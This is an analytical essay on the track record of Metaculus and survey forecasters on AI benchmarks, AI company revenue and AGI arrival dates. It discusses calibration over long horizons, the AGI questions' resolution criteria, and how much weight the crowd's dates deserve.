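Both early Metaculus forecasts were too high. On *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 users had a middle 50% range of 52% to 78.5%, well above the outcome. On *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), ten users had a range of 90.5% to 96.9%, also above the outcome. These users expected benchmark progress too early, whereas the tournament forecasters had expected it too late.

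Part of the FrontierMath error may be due to OpenAI's surprise announcement in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the survey median was about 30% below the eventual outcome before this announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The Metaculus users may have overreacted even more. The 25% score was also too high a starting point, because it came from OpenAI's own testing. o3 scored at most 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result.

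The latest recorded Metaculus estimates are closer, but they are weaker evidence of foresight because users could update them as results came out during the year. This applies to the forecasts on FrontierMath, a second question on SWE-bench Verified, and *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, which had nine forecasters. It also applies to *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), where 13 users came within 2% of the outcome.

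The survey's respondents greatly underestimated revenue and Cybench scores. Epoch AI suggests that many did not extrapolate from earlier Cybench scores, and that some thought companies would avoid publicizing a model's hacking skills. The organizers also gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* acknowledges that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

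The survey's revenue figure, $4.7 billion, was also out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and RE-Bench, 86% to 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, so respondents were slightly too cautious. The share was 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. These results show no general overconfidence about benchmarks, but the ranges came from individuals and can't be compared directly with the crowd ranges in Dillon's study.

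Even people who expect very fast progress erred in both directions. Eli writes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that staff of the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, did especially well on Cybench compared with other respondents, but that their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

A few Metaculus questions outside the survey have both a forecast and an outcome on record, but they are too few and too haphazard to count as a sample. On Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the crowd's median forecast for one year was $128 million, with a middle 50% range of $60 million to $214 million. The answer was $178 million, above the median but within the range. On Barnett's (2021) *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, the final forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%. This match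 shows little, because the final forecast came when the answer was almost settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that earlier forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were much too low.

Forecasters may also have expected too much progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025), an early median forecast from 14 users was 64.6% for the end of 2025. By November the median had dropped to 49.5%. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) cites a top score of 38.3% on the test makers' dashboard in February 2026. Metaculus may have accepted higher scores from other sources, so the size of the error is uncertain.

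Metaculus has also annulled some AI questions, which removes their forecasts from the record. In January 2025, it annulled one to which the crowd had given 90% (Metaculus, 2024). In 2026, 143 users forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, far more than for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest problems.

### The direction depends on the question

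Averaging all these errors would make the crowd look unbiased, which would be misleading for almost every kind of question. On yes-or-no questions about whether a development would occur by a certain date, the crowd tended to expect progress too early, though the evidence is weak and dates from 2021. The wording of these questions may contribute to this, because a question can resolve "no" even when AI is capable enough, if nobody attempts the task and documents the result in time.

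Benchmark questions are usually about the best score by any system, so a breakthrough at one company is enough to beat the forecast. That may help explain why the tournament forecasts were too low. But the small Metaculus crowds of early 2025 forecast scores that were too high on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

The tournament forecasts for computing power and paper counts were too high, but temporary shortages and publication schedules make it hard to draw a lesson about AI from them. In the 2025 survey, the median revenue forecast was too low, at only about half the actual figure. Questions about when something will happen can't yet settle whether forecasters expected progress too early or too late, because the record already includes events that came sooner than forecast but will include late ones only as they happen.

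## Does short-term accuracy support forecasts of AGI dates?

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive, and both can stay open until about 2200. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) covers a modest form of AGI. To count, a single system has to:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
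- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns in tricky sentences refer to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. As copied in Manifold's question of the same name, they include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The system also has to assemble a model car, according to Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI*. Both questions require somebody to test the system and announce it publicly, so the official date may be later than the date such a system first exists.

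### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives the median forecasts on record, with the middle 50% of the distribution in parentheses where it is available.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
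| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The Metaculus forecast date for general AI recently moved about three years later and then back. In February 2025, the median was April 4, 2030. It then moved to 2033 and was still there in June 2026. By December, the forecast was April 15, 2030, 11 days later than in February 2025.

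A few dozen people can cause such a swing. The question has about 1,900 forecasters, so by the √N rule roughly 44 new or updated forecasts are enough to move the Community Prediction noticeably. Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast only after 10% of the question's life, which is about 18 years here, so very old forecasts also stay in the aggregate, though with little weight.

A large shift doesn't mean the earlier forecast was bad. Suppose a crowd gives a 25% chance that general AI will arrive by a certain date. If the crowd is always calibrated, 25% of such forecasts come true. Half of those that later climb to 50% also come true, so at most half of all the forecasts can climb that far. When a date's probability reaches 50%, that date becomes the new median, so a calibrated crowd's median can move to its old 25th percentile up to half the time. The move from June 2033 to April 2030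 was smaller than that, since the 25th percentile in October 2025 was October 2028.

The median forecast also moves later as time passes without AGI, even if the forecaster has the probabilities right. If AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about five years away. A forecaster who knows this will give a median of 2032 at the start of 2027 and, if AGI still hasn't arrived, 2034 at the start of 2029.

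Repeated swings in both directions are more suspicious, because a forecaster who weighs evidence properly shouldn't keep reversing large updates. But real news can also point first one way and then the other, and a single question isn't enough to tell whether forecasters overreacted or responded properly to news.

Some of the forecast dates have passed. In March 2023 the crowd gave about a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by mid-2025, and in July 2025 Metaculus showed a 25% chance by December 28 of that year. In February 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 10, 2026. Neither arrived by these dates, but given these probabilities, that would happen 28% of the time (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75) even if the three outcomes were independent.

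Forecasts on related questions can also be checked against each other before AGI arrives. In October 2025, the crowd's median forecast was that superintelligent AI, far beyond human ability, would follow weakly general AI by 32.8 months. If weakly general AI arrived in October 2027, superintelligent AI would follow in July 2030, almost three years before the crowd expected general AI. A year later, the median gap was 28.1 months, and the same calculation put superintelligent AI ten months before general AI.

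These forecasts seem to have been partly separate guesses that nobody had reconciled, though they don't strictly contradict each other. Medians of lopsided distributions don't simply add up, only 357 people had forecast on superintelligence, and a superintelligent system might not have a robot that can build a model car.

### From a track record to a date

To get from the crowd's track record to confidence in its AGI dates, a reader has to accept four claims:

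1. The crowd forecast well on the questions that have resolved.
2. It forecasts about as well over horizons of many years.
3. Its skill on other subjects, and on narrow AI questions, carries over to AGI.
4. The resolution criteria describe what the reader means by AGI.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four claims, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four are true. The argument also relies on the Community Prediction's record on binary AI questions, where it beat chance by only a small margin. Most of those questions were short-range, and the ones in Dillon's study of AI forecasts had a median horizon of 77 days.

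### Accuracy over longer horizons

In a separate study from 2021, Dillon examined 798 resolved binary Metaculus questions on all subjects. The crowd was very well calibrated on forecasts made less than a year before resolution. On longer-range forecasts, it overestimated how often events would happen, and the error grew with the time to resolution.

However, the Brier score barely changed, from 0.151 for forecasts made within a year of resolution to about 0.17 for longer ones. If the crowd had been calibrated, the expected scores for the same forecasts would have been slightly worse, at 0.172 and about 0.19. As with Dillon's AI questions, more "no" outcomes than predicted can improve the score, because most forecasts were below 50%.

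Dillon found a similar tendency on PredictionBook, an older forecasting site with 1,369 forecasts made more than five years ahead. A correction fitted to those forecasts would lower a 50% forecast to 32%, although Dillon advised caution about the long-range corrections. If AGI forecasts had the same bias, correcting for it would make the crowd's median date later.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav examined how accuracy varied with forecast horizon on 557 resolved Metaculus questions. Across all forecasts, longer horizons were associated with very slightly worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.02). Between questions, there was no detectable relationship (−0.01, p = 0.8). Within a question, earlier forecasts were generally less accurate.

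These results are compatible because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and the distant future. For example, a hard question might be open for two months and an easy one for three years. One month before resolution, the crowd might have a Brier score of 0.25 on the hard question and 0.05 on the easy one, an average of 0.15. Two years before resolution, only the easy question is open, and the crowd might score 0.15 on it. The average is the same at both times, although the crowd's error on the easy question was three times as large two years ahead.

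Long-range questions could be easier because many are about slow-moving subjects, such as population, and because questions that stay open longer resolve "yes" less often. AGI doesn't obviously belong with these easier subjects, so the flat average across questions gives little reason to trust forecasts of its date, and the decline within questions is more relevant.

That decline doesn't show how far ahead the crowd can forecast accurately. niplav fitted two curves to the pooled Metaculus forecasts to estimate the horizon at which they become almost as bad as chance. One gave 3.6 years and the other 75 days, and niplav warned against trusting either number too much. The longest horizon in the data was just under four years, and half the forecasts had horizons of about four months or less. Prieto found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons on AI tournament questions, but that test could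 have missed a large decline.

Five-year forecasts are even scarcer. In March 2023, Grilo counted only eight questions that could receive a score from five years before resolution, none of them in the AI category. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Grilo also listed only one AI question with a score from three years before resolution. The Community Prediction scored 0.292 on it and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.007. This means the Community Prediction put about 46% on the correct answer and the Metaculus Prediction about 92%, although both combined the same users' forecasts.

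Eight questions are too few to reveal much about bias. If the crowd gives each event a 50% chance and is right, two or fewer will still happen 14% of the time, so that result wouldn't show that the crowd expects too much. If the true rate were 30%, two or fewer would happen 55% of the time, so an analyst looking for that result would miss a bias this large almost half the time. To catch it 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst would need about 40 independent questions. Independent questions are hard to find because one event, such as the pandemic, can upset many long-range forecasts at once.

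More questions will have become old enough to study since 2023. The crowd's AGI dates have also moved closer, and the median of April 2030 is now within the range of horizons that niplav studied. But a forecast's horizon is unknown until the question resolves. If general AI arrives in 2060, the December 2026 forecast will have had a horizon of more than 33 years, and nobody has tested the crowd's accuracy over a horizon close to that long.

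### From other questions to AGI

Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, but there is no clear set of events similar to AGI. Sempere (2023) argues more generally in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) to forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, bioweapons and climate technology.

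Both groups greatly underestimated AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

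Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend. The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters didn't lean towards any particular view of the long-run future.

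The institute therefore couldn't use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to prefer. Those estimates could still be right, since nobody knows the answers yet. The participants differed little in skill, which makes any correlation harder to find.

The evidence for Metaculus is indirect. The tournament had different forecasters, and the correlations were with beliefs about catastrophe, which depend on much more than when AGI arrives, including how dangerous people expect it to be. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be more useful, because they include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead.

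More recent forecasts suggest that general forecasting skill transfers poorly to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

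Todd also describes a long-range forecast that already looks far too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. This doesn't prove that AI forecasts are usually too late, because forecasts that are decades too early take much longer to be proven wrong.

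Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the usual techniques seem to fail there. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He adds that some experts see no anomaly. One surprise at 5% is weak evidence against a forecaster, but a run of surprises in the same direction is stronger evidence.

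These errors run in both directions, so they don't show whether to move the AGI dates earlier or later. Dillon's long-range data suggest that events come later than forecast, while recent AI results suggest that they come sooner. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. AGI involves both technical ability and broad usefulness, so it isn't clear which of these patterns forecasts of it will follow.

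### What the criteria measure

In the forum debate of March 2023, one commenter asked why people were still forecasting weakly general AI when Microsoft researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the question was really about its specific criteria. David Mathers objected to the criteria of both AGI questions because they don't require AI to automate all labor or scientific research. He called them "technical benchmarks that aren't that important on their own," which people presume will accompany the changes they care about.

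A system could therefore meet the criteria and still be unable to replace most office workers, for example because it can't manage projects that last for weeks. A highly capable system could also fail to meet them. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make chemical weapons reveals that it is an AI in a Turing test. AI companies also rarely publish enough about their training data to show that it contains fewer than ten SAT exams. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of previously unsolved mathematics problems, but the question about weakly general AI was still open.

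Some users may also ignore the resolution criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI. If they do, the Community Prediction combines forecasts of different events, and even a perfect track record on other questions wouldn't show how to interpret its median.

Other definitions come with very different dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts, including one from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that defined AGI as outperforming top professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. In spring 2026 the panel's median was 2050, while Metaculus' median for general AI in June was 2033. Different people made the two forecasts, so the definitions may explain only part of the 17-year gap. Metaculus' criteria are stricter in one respect, because they include a physical task.

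### How much weight to give the dates

Guy Raveh said the AGI forecasts are no more informative than a coin flip about whether AGI will come in one period or another. The crowd gives even odds on AGI coming before or after its median, so the dispute is about where the median should be. Raveh saw no default distribution to compare it with. In another forum debate, a critic argued that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for something without a base rate.

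The critics are right that the evidence is missing, but its absence doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. A defender in the same debate said they would still trust Metaculus more than a newspaper column on unfamiliar subjects. The critic replied that if both are pure noise, neither deserves any trust. That is true, but Metaculus's record on AI, though weak, isn't pure noise, and a reader who ignores its dates still needs another source for an estimate.

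Grilo was unsure how far to trust Metaculus but was not convinced that its AI forecasts should be ignored. Grilo noted that the research organization Epoch (now Epoch AI) had given Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when it combined judgment-based AGI forecasts. That was more than it gave several well-known individual forecasts, but less than it gave Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters.

Epoch's weight was a judgment about credibility, so it isn't evidence that the dates are accurate. It does show how partial trust works in practice. If Metaculus gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other sources average 30%, a weight of 0.23 raises the combined estimate from 30% to 37%. Gabriel Mukobi also suggested using the crowd's forecast in a limited way, by forming one's own view, comparing it with the crowd's and watching how the crowd's forecast changes.
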